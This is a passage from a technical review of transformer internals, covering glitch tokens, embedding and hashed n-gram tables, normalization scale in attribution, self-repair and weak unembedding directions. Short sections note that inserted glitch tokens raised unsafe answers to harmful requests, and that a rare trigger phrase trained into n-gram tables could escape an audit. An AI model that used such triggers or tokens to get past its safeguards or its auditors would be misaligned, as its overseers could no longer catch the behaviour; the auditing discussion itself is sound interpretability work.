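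Tang and colleagues tested every vocabulary entry of ten models, including versions of Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8. They asked each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters, and called it a glitch token if the model failed any of the three. By this definition, glitch tokens make up 12% to 20% of each vocabulary. Tokens that the model failed to repeat make up 7% to 10%, which is still far more than Land and Bartolo found. The main reason is probably that Land and Bartolo counted a token only if the model gave the right token almost no probability, while Tang and colleagues counted any inexact copy as a failure. The number of glitch tokens also depends on the model's layers. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 had 22,026 glitch tokens, while the 70-billion version, which has the same vocabulary, had 15,878.

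Most glitch-token failures probably don't come from embedding rows that training never touched, but many do involve the row. An earlier method that only blends a glitch token's row with the rows of normal neighbours fixed 58% of cases on average. Tang and colleagues instead leave the weights unchanged and replace each glitch token with other tokens that spell the same text, testing several replacements and choosing the best. This fixed 85% of cases. It also reduced the share of harmful requests with inserted glitch tokens that received unsafe answers from 23.4% to 6.1%. The text was the same before and after the replacement, so the difference comes from which rows the models received.

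### Models with much larger tables

In 2025 and 2026, several developers moved a large part of their models' parameters into lookup tables. A lookup needs almost no computation, however large the table is. Google's Gemma 3n and the small versions of Gemma 4 have per-layer embeddings, which give every layer its own short vector for each token. In Gemma 4 E2B, the per-layer table stores 256 numbers for each of 262,144 tokens at each of 35 layers, according to *Gemma 4: Architecture and Multimodal Innovations* (2026), a technical blog post. The total is 2.3 billion parameters. Google's *Gemma 3n model overview* explains that a device can keep per-layer embeddings in ordinary storage and fetch them as each layer runs.

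Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, went further with Engram, a module that looks up short sequences of tokens (n-grams) instead of single tokens. It first merges tokens that differ only in details such as capitalization. It then takes the sequences of two and three tokens that end at the current position, and converts each into row numbers with eight hash functions, which are fixed formulas that scatter sequences over a table. The rows it finds form a vector $e$. If $h$ is the residual stream at that point and $d$ its width, the module adds

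$$\alpha\,W_V e, \qquad \alpha = \text{sigmoid}\!\left(\frac{\text{RMSNorm}(h)\cdot\text{RMSNorm}(W_K e)}{\sqrt{d}}\right),$$

together with a small correction from neighbouring positions. The gate $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. It opens on names and set phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way", and closes when the retrieved vector doesn't fit the context.

The next table shows how the parameters are divided. Google DeepMind's embedding figures include the ordinary embedding table, whereas the Engram figures cover only the n-gram tables.

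| Model | Parameters in lookup tables | Other parameters | What selects a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 2.8 billion | 2.3 billion | current token |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 3.5 billion | 4.5 billion | current token |
| Engram-27B | 5.7 billion | 21 billion | last 2 or 3 tokens |
| Engram-40B | 18.5 billion | 21 billion | last 2 or 3 tokens |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 196 billion | 552 billion | last 2, 3 or 4 tokens |

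DeepSeek isn't alone in using n-gram tables in a released model. *NGM* (2026) lists Qwen3.8-Flash-Next among the models with hashed n-gram tables and gates.

When Cheng and colleagues switched off Engram's output in a trained model, scores on tests of factual knowledge fell to between 29% and 44% of their original level, while reading comprehension kept 81% to 93%. They conclude that the tables are the model's main store of facts. *STAPLE* (2026) reports larger losses in mathematics and programming than in knowledge after removing all 12 extra embedding tables that a model had received late in its training. The average over ten tests fell from 45.6 to 32.2. The score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell by 31 points and scores on two programming tests by 27 and 23, but the score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell by only 7. Test format may explain part of the contrast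 between the two studies, because guessing gives a quarter of the marks on MMLU, which is multiple choice, while one wrong step can spoil a mathematics solution or a program.

Both experiments remove tables from models that have learned to rely on them, without retraining. The drops therefore show dependence, but may overstate how much worse a model trained without tables would be. *EmbeddingGemma 2* left out Gemma's per-layer table, fine-tuned the model with per-layer inputs computed from the main embedding instead, and got slightly better results on images, documents and video.

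The tables also change what the layers do. An ordinary model can take about six layers to work out that "Wales" at the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales" refers to a person. With Engram, a lookup can supply much of this. Cheng and colleagues found that the vectors at layer 5 of Engram-27B most resemble those at about layer 12 of a model of the same size without tables. Researchers who analysed only the attention and MLP layers of such a model would miss the work that the tables do in place of those layers.

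### Can an auditor simply list the rows?

An embedding table has a finite number of rows, and each row corresponds to a single token. An auditor could therefore examine every row, whereas nobody can run an attention layer on every possible text. By this argument, the table should be the easiest part of the model to check for anything unwanted.

Some questions can be answered by examining the whole embedding table. The searches for glitch tokens covered whole vocabularies, and Tang and colleagues could count failures without sampling error. Comparing a model's table before and after fine-tuning shows exactly which rows changed. An auditor could list every vector that Open-1B's first attention layer can receive at a position.

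What a row does is much harder to determine, because each row mixes many properties in the same few thousand numbers. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (2026) averaged the embedding rows of Gemma 2 27B over the words of stories about different emotions. The averages for "afraid" and "scared" had a cosine similarity of 0.96, and much of the contrast between pleasant and unpleasant emotions was present before any layer ran. Another signal was mostly missing, with a correlation of 0.18 in the embeddings and 0.67 at layer 31. These are averages over whole stories, so they partly reflect word choice, and they don't show what any single row contributes.

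Listing the direct effects of the rows does not solve the problem either. Open-1B has 128,256 rows, which give 16.4 billion pairs of input and output tokens, and the "utions" example shows that a large entry may have no useful function. Effects through the layers depend on the context, as with the line-break feature. An auditor who wants to know whether a row helps to trigger some behaviour still has to test the model on texts, and there is no complete list of texts to test.

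Some inputs never pass through the table. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash uses a separate network to convert an image into vectors, which the model inserts among the text embeddings. The 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 4 has no such network and projects image patches and pieces of sound directly into the embedding space. Developers can also train prompt vectors, which they place before the text to steer a model, and these need not match any row. In all three cases, the layers receive vectors that are not in the table. Some of the experiments on safety-relevant behaviour discussed later change only the input vectors.

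N-gram tables weaken the argument further. Gemma's per-layer embeddings are large, but each entry still belongs to one token and one layer. DeepSeek uses 48 hashed tables of about 16 million rows each, about 770 million in total, and no row belongs to a single phrase. *Memory Grafting* (2026) explains that hashing is used because there are too many possible n-grams to list. Cheng and colleagues' vocabulary has about 99,000 entries after merging, which allows nearly 10 billion two-token sequences. A table of 16 million rows would therefore have about 600 two-token sequences per row, or about 60 million three-token sequences per row. Most of these sequences never occur in real text, and the eight hash functions make it unlikely that two common phrases share all their rows.

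These tables also remove the limitation that made single-token rows seem harmless, because a row selected by four tokens can be specific to a phrase. The table itself can therefore hold a simple conditional behaviour, subject to the gate. An auditor can compute which rows the model will fetch for any given text. A small share of phrases accounts for most lookups, so checking the common ones would cover most ordinary use, but it would miss a rare phrase that someone had deliberately trained the model to respond to.

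## Normalization layers and the error of treating their scale as constant

Embedding tables have many parameters but do almost no computation. Normalization layers have very few parameters, and once these are folded into neighbouring weights, only the division by the normalization scale remains. Treating this scale as constant introduces an error whose size depends on how the scale changes when a component changes.

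### The geometry of LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Let $\mathbf{1}$ be the vector of all ones, $d$ the width of the residual stream and $\|x\|$ the length of a vector. Subtracting the mean $\mu$ from every entry of $x$ removes the part of $x$ that points along $\mathbf{1}$. Dividing by the scale then gives the remainder a fixed length of $\sqrt{d}$. RMSNorm does only the division. Leaving out gain and bias,

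$$\text{LN}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x-\mu\mathbf{1}}{\|x-\mu\mathbf{1}\|}, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \sqrt{d}\,\frac{x}{\|x\|}.$$

*Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (2026) describes the outputs of normalization layers as points on spheres. With a width of three, RMSNorm puts every vector on a sphere, while LayerNorm puts it on a circle. With a width of two, LayerNorm can give only $(1,-1)$ or $(-1,1)$, so it keeps only which entry was larger. The gain then stretches the sphere into an ellipsoid, and LayerNorm's bias shifts it.

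The gain and bias are the same for all vectors, so they cannot restore the mean and length that each vector loses in layer normalization, as Gupta, Ozdemir and colleagues (2026) explain in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*. Since every layer receives a normalized copy, no layer receives the length of the residual vector directly. The length still determines how far a later addition can turn the vector.

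Gupta and colleagues also tested whether trained models use the centring step. They ran seven models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, five with LayerNorm and two with RMSNorm, on a million tokens of Wikipedia and measured the angle between the residual vector and the all-ones vector $\mathbf{1}$. In every model except GPT-2 XL, the angle before normalization averaged 90 degrees with little spread, so there was almost nothing for centring to remove. They also trained GPT-2-style models of up to a billion parameters with each method and found the same result throughout training. Arbitrarily chosen directions gave similar angles, which suggests that the all-ones direction is not special.

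This is good evidence that the removed component is small, though Gupta and colleagues didn't measure how a trained model's predictions change without centring. Centring makes little difference to attribution, even in GPT-2 XL, because it can be folded exactly into the weights.

### What a frozen scale leaves out

Write $N(x) = \sqrt{d}\,x/\|x\|$ for RMSNorm without its gain. Changing one entry $x_j$ has two effects. It changes the numerator of output $j$, and it changes the length that divides every output. By the product rule,

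$$\frac{\partial N_i}{\partial x_j} = \sqrt{d}\left(\frac{\delta_{ij}}{\|x\|} - \frac{x_i x_j}{\|x\|^3}\right),$$

where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise. With $\hat{x} = x/\|x\|$ for the direction of $x$, the full matrix of derivatives is

$$J = \frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|x\|}\left(I - \hat{x}\hat{x}^{\top}\right).$$

The bracket is a projection that removes the part of any change that points along $x$, because making a vector longer or shorter doesn't alter its normalized version. If the scale is treated as constant, the second term of the derivative vanishes and only $\frac{\sqrt{d}}{\|x\|}I$ remains. *Transforming Rank* (2026) lists both matrices. For LayerNorm, $x - \mu\mathbf{1}$ replaces $x$, and a second projection removes the all-ones direction.

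The missing projection term matters because $x$ is the sum of everything the model has added at that position. Changing one component also changes the normalized contribution of every other component, and the projection term accounts for this effect. If the scale is frozen, each component affects only its own contribution.

Suppose an attention head contributed $(3, 0)$ to a residual vector of $(6, 8)$. For simplicity, suppose also that normalization divides the vector by its length, which is 10, and gives $(0.6, 0.8)$. If the scale is frozen at 10, removing the head gives $(0.3, 0.8)$, so the head appears to contribute 0.3 to the first coordinate and nothing to the second. But the vector without the head is $(3, 8)$, whose length is about 8.54, and recomputing the scale gives $(0.351, 0.936)$. Removing the head therefore lowers the first coordinate by 0.249 and raises the second from 0.8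 to 0.936, although the head added nothing to the second coordinate.

The next table compares the two results with a prediction from the derivative and repeats the calculation for a head that contributed a tenth as much.

| Removed contribution | Method | Change in first coordinate | Change in second coordinate |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | Frozen scale | −0.300 | 0 |
| (3, 0) | Derivative | −0.192 | +0.144 |
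| (3, 0) | Recomputed scale | −0.249 | +0.136 |
| (0.3, 0) | Frozen scale | −0.0300 | 0 |
| (0.3, 0) | Derivative | −0.0192 | +0.0144 |
| (0.3, 0) | Recomputed scale | −0.0197 | +0.0144 |

For the large contribution, the derivative is no more accurate than the frozen scale on the first coordinate. For the small contribution, the derivative is almost exact, while the frozen scale still overstates the change in the first coordinate by about half and misses the change in the second entirely. *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) proves that the derivative's error shrinks with the square of the change. The frozen scale's error usually shrinks only in proportion to the change, so it remains the same fraction of the effect.

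### What normalization can compute

Because one entry can affect all the others, normalization can do the work of an activation function. Take a number $t$, form the pair $(t, 1)$ and divide it by its length:

$$\left(\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+1}},\ \frac{1}{\sqrt{t^2+1}}\right).$$

The first output is an S-shaped curve. It is −0.95 at $t = -3$, 0 at $t = 0$ and 0.95 at $t = 3$, so it roughly indicates the sign of $t$. The second output is 0.32, 1 and 0.32 at the same points. Like an absolute value, it is the same at −3 and 3, so a later linear map could use it to pick out extreme values of either sign.

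By repeating such steps, a network can classify points with normalization as its only nonlinearity. A network of width three, with two normalization steps between three linear maps, can learn to separate two interleaved spirals. With more layers, the same design can almost separate two classes that alternate across eight sections of a sphere. The normalization steps between the linear maps stretch and fold the data until a flat boundary can divide the classes. These toy tasks have only two or three dimensions, so they show what normalization can do but not whether language models use it this way.

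Normalization also affects which tokens attention can select. An attention head scores each earlier token by the dot product of a query vector with that token's key vector. Suppose the keys are $(3, 1)$, $(3, -1)$, $(-2, 0)$ and $(1, 0)$. The last key lies inside the triangle formed by the other three, so for any nonzero query at least one of them scores higher. Scaling every key to length 1 leaves the last key at $(1, 0)$ but changes the first two to about $(0.95, 0.32)$ and $(0.95, -0.32)$, so a query of $(1, 0)$ gives the last key the highest score.

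Brody, Alon and Yahav (2023), in *On the Expressivity Role of LayerNorm in Transformers' Attention*, looked for such unselectable keys in a four-layer language model with a width of only 8. Without the scaling step, between 32% and 51% of keys in each layer could never receive the highest score. Scaling made every key selectable, and the model reached a lower loss. In a second experiment, a one-layer model had to name the most frequent token in a sequence. Centring makes every key perpendicular to $\mathbf{1}$, so a query along $\mathbf{1}$ attends to all keys equally, as counting requires. The model without centring also learned the task but needed three times as many steps.

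Brody and colleagues found these effects mainly in small models. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a key rarely lies inside the convex hull of the others, and a large model can count in other ways. The experiment still shows that attention after normalization can do something that attention on the raw vectors can't. In large models, unusually large activations provide better evidence that normalization affects attention.

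### Large activations that set the scale

In many language models, the residual vector at the first token contains a few entries thousands of times larger than normal. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) traced these spikes through Llama and Qwen models. One or two early layers, usually MLPs, add the spikes, which stay in the residual stream until late layers add values of the opposite sign. In Llama 3 8B, 99.8% of the tokens in the vocabulary produce a spike when placed first in the text.

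The spikes' huge entries dominate the vector's length, so after RMSNorm's division nearly every other entry is close to zero. The next layer receives almost the same vector whatever the first token was. The token's key is therefore nearly constant, which lets many heads learn to attend to it by default when no other token is relevant. Researchers call such a token an attention sink.

Freezing the normalization scale hides what happens when a large component is removed. Suppose a spike makes a token's residual vector 100 times as long. Attribution would correctly show that the other components contribute almost nothing to the next layer. But removing the spike while keeping the recorded scale would leave those contributions at 1% of their full strength. In the real model, they would return to full strength, and the token might stop being a sink.

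Sinks can also form without spikes. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch with different normalization layouts. Adding an RMSNorm to each layer's output cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the sink ratio, a measure of how many heads attend heavily to a sink, fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. In another run, replacing normalization with a function that acts on each entry separately cut the largest activation to 153 and raised the sink ratio to 61%.

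Spikes may also form because they reduce large gradients during training. Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, start from the factor $1/\|x\|$ in the derivative, so a long residual vector passes back a small gradient. Many later tokens attend to a sink, so their gradients accumulate there, typically to between 10 and 100 times the average of other early tokens. A spike weakens this gradient before it reaches the rest of the stream. When Chen and colleagues reduced the gradients in another way, the spikes shrank and the attention sinks remained, as their explanation predicts.

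Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks*, describe a related pattern in which a few fixed coordinates are large at nearly every position, not just at the first token. In one model with 25 billion parameters, the gain for such a coordinate was as low as 0.004, while most gains were close to 1. The large value therefore hardly reaches the next layer, but it still counts towards the scale and so makes the other coordinates smaller. If one coordinate's absolute value is a fraction $r$ of the vector's length, the rest of the normalized vector has a length proportional to $\sqrt{1-r^2}$. Raising $r$ from 0.9 to 0.99 shrinks that length to about a third of what it was.

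To test whether models need these large values, Qiu and colleagues trained 2-billion-parameter models with limits on their activations. A limit of 100 made training fail, and a limit of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. Most of the instability came from attention sinks. When they added gates to the attention layers, which largely removes the sinks, training succeeded even with a limit of 10, and the loss rose by only 0.003. They then gave that version a learned gate after each normalization, so that it could rescale vectors without large activations. The largest activation fell from 2,800 to 430, and the loss fell by 0.006. The changes in loss are small, but they fit the view that the large values serve to rescale the others. Qiu and colleagues don't explain why models need this rescaling.

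When the scale is frozen, a component that writes to one of these coordinates seems to have a negligible influence on the next layer because the coordinate's gain is tiny. The component may still control how strongly that layer receives everything else by changing the scale. Some last-layer neurons affect the final scale in a similar way, as a later section describes.

### Gain vectors

Learned gains can improve training even though they make up very few of a model's parameters, only 80,640 of 1.03 billion in one Llama-style model. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Negligible in Size, Significant in Effect*, trained models of 0.12 billion parameters with and without gains. At the same learning rate, the final loss was about 0.028 higher without gains, and the model with gains needed 1.4 times fewer tokens to reach the same loss. Retuning the learning rate for the model without gains reduced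 the gap in loss to about 0.015.

This result is surprising, because a gain that folds into the next matrix adds nothing to what the model can represent. The benefit must therefore come from how the model learns. Wang and colleagues analyse a simplified case, in which one matrix $W$ follows a normalization with gain $\gamma$ and training minimizes squared error. If $w_j$ is column $j$ of $W$, $a_j = \gamma_j w_j$ is the folded column and $w_j^{*}$ is its target, then

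$$\frac{da_j}{dt} = \left(\gamma_j^2 I + w_j w_j^{\top}\right)\left(w_j^{*} - a_j\right).$$

The first bracket would be $I$ without the gain. Because $\gamma_j$ starts at 1 and grows with $w_j$, a column that is already in use learns faster. The proof covers only this simple case, but it explains how a parameter that is redundant in the finished model can still have helped during training.

Whether a gain is redundant depends on its position. Gemma 3 also normalizes the outputs of its attention and MLP layers before adding them to the residual stream. No linear map directly follows these output gains, so they can't be folded into one, and they affect how much each layer adds to the stream. In Gemma-style models with 0.5 billion parameters, Wang and colleagues found that weight decay lowered the loss when applied to the gains before linear maps but raised it when applied to the output gains.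 *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) reports a more extreme result for small models trained on logic problems. Accuracy was between about 80% and 100% with weight decay on the normalization parameters, but every version trained without it stayed near 50%, the level of guessing.

Output normalization also changes how researchers have to calculate attributions. OLMo 3 normalizes each layer's output, so the sum of its attention heads' outputs isn't what enters the residual stream. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) describes an analysis of the 7-billion-parameter version that left out this normalization. The analysis added up every component's contribution along a direction linked to refusing requests, and the total was 3.05 times the true value. It still passed an automatic check, which required only that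 the total be at least 90% of the true value.

According to *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), multiplying each contribution by the gain and dividing by the recorded scale brought the ratio to 0.9999. The recorded scale is the right one here because the aim is to account for what the model did on a given text. Predicting what would happen without one of the heads is different, because removing it would change the scale of that layer's output, and with it the contributions of all the other heads in the layer.

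### Self-repair through the final scale

Researchers who ablate a component often find that the output changes less than they expected, an effect called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda (2024) showed in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* that part of this effect comes from the final normalization, which applies the same operation whether or not a component is missing. Self-repair is usually attributed to later layers changing their output to compensate for the missing component.

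They studied individual attention heads in GPT-2, Llama 7B and Pythia, a family of open research models. For the Pythia models they used a million tokens of ordinary training text. On each token they replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text, and measured the change in the logit of the correct next token. They compared this with the change in the head's frozen-scale effect (their "direct effect"). If a head contributes 0.5 to the correct logit but replacing its output lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is about 0.3.

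Let $S$ be the final normalization scale before the ablation and $S'$ the scale after it. For a head in the last layer with nothing but the final normalization after it, Rushing and Nanda derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's frozen-scale effect. If the ablation shortens the residual vector, $S/S'$ is above 1 and all the existing logits grow. Suppose that the correct logit is 10, the head contributed 1 of this and $S/S'$ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.20 − 1.02, or −0.82. A 2% change in the scale has made up for 18% of the head's contribution.

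The scale usually falls. For one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2% of tokens on which the head had the largest frozen-scale effect. The ratio $S/S'$ of the original scale to the new one was above 1 on 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with output from unrelated text, on 99% when they used the head's average output, and on all of them when they used zero. They suggest that a head with a strong effect often writes in the same direction as other components, so removing its output shortens the vector, and an unrelated replacement rarely makes up the lost length.

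Zeroing the output of another head in that layer sometimes raised the correct logit, even though the head had been contributing positively to it. Pythia's attention and MLP layers run in parallel, so no other layer comes after this head, and only the normalization could have caused the rise.

Across many layers and models, the change in the final scale offset around 30% of a head's frozen-scale effect. This figure covers only the 2% of tokens on which each head has the largest effect, and Rushing and Nanda limited each token's share to between 0% and 100% because the original values were too extreme to average. In places, they instead describe the 30% as a share of the self-repair, which is a different quantity. They recommend treating the number as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise measurement.

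Self-repair differs between heads in the same layer, and for a single head it can be close to zero on one token and larger than the head's original effect on another. For some heads in Pythia-410M, the frozen-scale effect had no clear relation to the result of ablating the head. The part of self-repair due to normalization was largest in later layers.

Some of the remaining repair comes from MLP neurons that normally cancel part of a head's output and do so less when that output is removed. In Llama 7B, the most important such neuron made up for at least 10% of one head's effect in over 40% of the cases examined. These neurons vary by prompt. In Pythia-160M, no single neuron was among the top ten on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

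Rushing and Nanda conclude that repair through the scale is a side effect of how ablation changes the length of the residual vector. To limit it, they suggest either not replacing the head's output with zero or freezing the normalization during the ablation. Freezing is reasonable for measuring what a head itself writes towards a token, but it is a poor choice if part of the head's normal function is to lengthen the vector, because the frozen scale hides the loss of that function.

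### When freezing is harmless

For the final normalization, the error has a simple form. Let $x$ be the final residual vector and $c$ the contribution that someone removes. With RMSNorm, the logits after the removal are

$$z_{\text{recomputed}} = \rho\, z_{\text{frozen}}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\|x\|}{\|x-c\|}.$$

In the $(6, 8)$ example, $\rho$ is 1.17, which turns $(0.3, 0.8)$ into $(0.351, 0.936)$. Every logit is off by the same factor, so freezing the final scale can't change which token ranks first after an ablation, but it does change the gaps between logits and therefore how confident the model appears. With LayerNorm, close rankings can change too, because the bias adds a constant to each logit that doesn't grow with $\rho$. In earlier layers the effects are harder to predict, because a larger input can push a neuron past its threshold or make a head concentrate on fewer tokens.

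The approximation is exact when the change leaves the vector's length unchanged, as when an intervention turns $(6, 8)$ into $(8, 6)$. It is close when the removed contribution is short and roughly perpendicular to everything else. If such a contribution has a tenth of the vector's length, $\rho$ is 1.005, and recomputing the scale changes a gap of 10 between two logits to 10.05. If a contribution of the same length instead points in the same direction as the rest of the vector, removing it changes only the vector's length, so the 10% fall in every gap under a frozen scale is entirely error.

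When a component's contribution is small, the error from treating the scale as constant is therefore small compared with the logits. The estimated effect of one neuron among thousands may be a logit shift of 0.01, and it rarely matters if the true shift is 0.007. But the error can still be a large share of the neuron's own effect, and similar errors add up when someone removes a whole group of components.

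Freezing the scale is harmless for comparing contributions to the same vector on one prompt, because it divides all of them by the same number. An attribution graph can therefore correctly show that one feature contributed twice as much as another to a logit. Errors arise when researchers use these contributions to predict the effect of an ablation. Baroni and colleagues put the average error of such predictions in GPT-2 Small at roughly 49%. The section on models without normalization explains this result.

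Attribution patching is a linear approximation that uses the model's derivatives to estimate the effect of replacing an activation, so it includes the projection term that a frozen scale leaves out. Baroni and colleagues expected LayerNorm to be a main source of the method's errors, because LayerNorm's derivative is zero for any change along the residual vector. They compared GPT-2 Small with a version fine-tuned to work without LayerNorm, on 480 prompts in which the model must identify which of two people receives something. The estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm, which suggests that other nonlinear steps limit the method.

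Freezing the scale is least accurate for components like the last one in the four-number example, which lengthen the final residual vector only in directions that have no effect on the unembedding's output. The unembedding matrix determines how much of the residual space these directions span.

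## The unembedding matrix and the directions it almost ignores

The unembedding matrix has one row per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with the final normalized vector. Moving that vector in some directions changes many logits a lot, while moving it in others hardly changes any. A component that writes in one of these weak directions seems to do nothing if researchers look only at its contribution to the logits. But it still lengthens the residual vector, and any later layer can read what it wrote.

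### Singular values

A singular value decomposition splits a matrix into separate channels, each with an input direction, an output pattern and a strength. For the unembedding, with the gain vector folded in,

$$W_U = \sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}.$$

Each $v_i$ is a direction of the residual stream, each $u_i$ is a pattern of scores over the vocabulary, and the singular value $s_i$ is the strength of the channel between them. The $v_i$ have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, and the same holds for the $u_i$. If a vector $x$ contains an amount $a_i = v_i \cdot x$ of each direction, then

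$$W_U x = \sum_i s_i a_i u_i, \qquad \|W_U x\|^2 = \sum_i s_i^2 a_i^2.$$

If a direction's singular value is zero, moving $x$ along that direction changes no logit. If the singular value is close to zero, only a very large move has a visible effect. Suppose a model has two directions, with singular values of 10 and 0.1, and the final vector contains 1 unit of the strong direction and 20 of the weak one. The strong part contributes a vector of length 10 to the logits, and the weak part a vector of length 2. Yet the weak part accounts for nearly all of the final vector's length, and therefore of the normalization scale.

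In the four-number example, the last two coordinates had singular values of exactly zero. That model had four coordinates and only two tokens, so some directions had to have no effect on the logits. A real model has far more tokens than coordinates, so it doesn't have to have weak directions. If Open-1B's unembedding contained independent random numbers, its smallest singular value would be about three quarters of its largest, so weak directions have to come from training.

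*Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024) plots the singular values of Llama 2 13B's unembedding matrix. One is far larger than the rest, and its direction closely tracks how common each token is. The others decline slowly and drop only at the very end.

### Four meanings of "null space"

Papers use similar words for four different sets of directions.

| Set of directions | What defines it | Example |
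|---|---|---|
| Exact null space | The singular value is 0 | The all-ones direction, once LayerNorm's centring is folded in |
| Effective null space | The singular value is close to 0 | About 12 of 768 directions in GPT-2 Small |
| Dark subspace | The singular value is among the smallest 5% | 205 of 4,096 directions in Qwen3-8B |
| Low-variance directions | Activations hardly vary along them | All but about 60 of 4,096 directions in Llama 3.1 8B, on 200 prompts |

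An unembedding matrix rarely has an exact null space when the model has more tokens than coordinates. The all-ones direction is an exception, but it matters little in practice because LayerNorm's centring removes that part of the vector anyway. A direction that raises every logit by the same amount can have a large singular value without changing the probabilities, so researchers often subtract the average row from the unembedding before they decompose it.

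Stolfo and colleagues call the last dozen or so directions of GPT-2 Small's unembedding matrix, which have very small singular values, its "effective null space". Cancedda defines the dark subspace as a fixed share of the directions. A 5% share would be 38 directions in GPT-2 Small, about three times as many, so a result about the dark subspace may depend on directions that still affect the logits.

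In some models these directions affect the logits considerably. Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026), in *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, measured the dark part of the last layer's residual vector on ordinary text. In Qwen3-8B the dark part was 77% as long as the whole vector, and its contribution to the logits was 11% as long as the whole logit vector. In Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 58% and 25%. Because the dark part is perpendicular to the rest of the vector, we can roughly estimate from these figures that, per unit of length, it moves the logits about a tenth as much as the rest in Qwen, but more than a third as much in Llama.

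Directions in which activations vary little need not be related to the unembedding matrix. Researchers add steering vectors to a model's activations to change its behaviour, for example to make it more formal. In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) argue that many different steering vectors have the same effect, because the path from a middle layer to the logits ignores most directions. To estimate how many directions it ignores, they recorded activations on 200 prompts and counted the directions in which the activations varied by more than a small amount. They found 57 to 63 out of 4,096 in Llama 3.1 8B, depending on the layer, and 116 to 139 out of 2,048 in Qwen2.5-3B.

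These counts depend on the prompts as much as on the model. Two hundred vectors can vary along at most 199 directions, so with one vector per prompt, the method would have found thousands of "null" directions in any model of this width. A direction that is active only on Finnish text would also count as null in a sample of English prompts, even if adding a vector along it made the model answer in Finnish. Venkatesh and Kurapath acknowledge they didn't verify that their low-variance directions are the ones the output ignores.

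Their own logit measurements suggest that many perpendicular directions do matter. Adding a perpendicular vector of the same length to a steering vector hardly changed how classifiers rated the text for traits such as formality. But it did change the model's predictions, shifting the logits 54% to 105% as much as the steering vector itself had.

### The first token as an attention sink

Cancedda originally suspected that models store information about the whole text in weak directions, where it wouldn't disturb the next prediction. To see which components could do this, Cancedda compared the output matrices of Llama 2's attention heads and MLP layers with the singular directions of the unembedding. Components differed greatly, with some heads and a few early MLP layers writing mainly to the dark subspace.

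The MLP layers might have been writing to these weak directions because their output was useless and training had moved it to where it would barely affect the predictions. Cancedda tested this on 405 short English prompts by removing the weakest directions from one MLP layer's output at a time. In the 13-billion-parameter model, two layers mattered far more than the others. For the MLP in layer 3 (counting from 0), the loss stayed high until the filter let through the weakest 5% of directions, so the model needs what this layer writes there.

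The layer mainly affects the first token, to which it adds a very long vector that lies almost entirely in the dark subspace, like the spikes described in the previous section. The last few layers replace this vector with the prediction for the second token. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the MLP in layer 1 adds the vector, and in the 70-billion-parameter model the vector forms in two steps, in layers 2 and 8.

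In Cancedda's account, this dark vector makes the first token an attention sink by attracting heads that have nothing relevant to attend to. A head's attention weights over the available tokens must sum to 1, so such a head needs a token whose contribution does little harm.

To check whether the dark subspace has other uses, Cancedda swapped the filtered parts of the residual vectors between prompts, always at the same position. Every prompt starts with the same special token, and later tokens can't influence it, so the swap left the first token's vector unchanged and disturbed all the others. With the swap, the last 5% of directions no longer made a special difference to the loss, but they did when Cancedda filtered only the first token. Cancedda concluded that attention sinks are the main function of the dark subspace.

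Removing the next 25% of directions after layer 12, while leaving the dark subspace intact, raised the loss only from 2.47 to 2.74. Removing directions that both the embedding and the unembedding almost ignore damaged generated text much more. After a prompt about watching grizzly bears in Alaska, the filtered model produced fragments such as "the 15, the 16, the 15, the 17". A filter of the same size that kept the sink produced fluent sentences about grizzly bears. This fits the idea that heads without a sink copy too much from other tokens.

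A few later tokens also attract attention from many positions, and from about layer 13 onwards the dark subspace holds an unusually large share of their vectors. This pattern remained unexplained. The vectors don't resemble the first token's, so they may be additional sinks in another part of the dark subspace or serve some other purpose.

### Following the text or relying on memory

Kuleshova and colleagues revisited the idea that weak directions help a model use its context. They worked with Qwen3-8B and the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, and they never altered the first token, so their results don't depend on its role as an attention sink.

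They began with copying. Each of 128 test sequences consisted of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens again. A language model can't predict the first half, but it normally predicts the second half almost perfectly by looking back. In four consecutive layers, Kuleshova and colleagues exchanged the dark part of each vector with that of another sequence at the same position. If $h_{\perp}$ is the part of the vector outside the dark subspace and $h'_{\text{d}}$ is the other sequence's dark part, the altered vector is

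$$\hat{h} = \|h\|\,\frac{h_{\perp}+h'_{\text{d}}}{\|h_{\perp}+h'_{\text{d}}\|}.$$

Because the altered vector is rescaled to its original length, the next RMSNorm layer divides it by the same number as before. The swap therefore can't act by changing that scale, and any effect has to come from what later components read from the vector.

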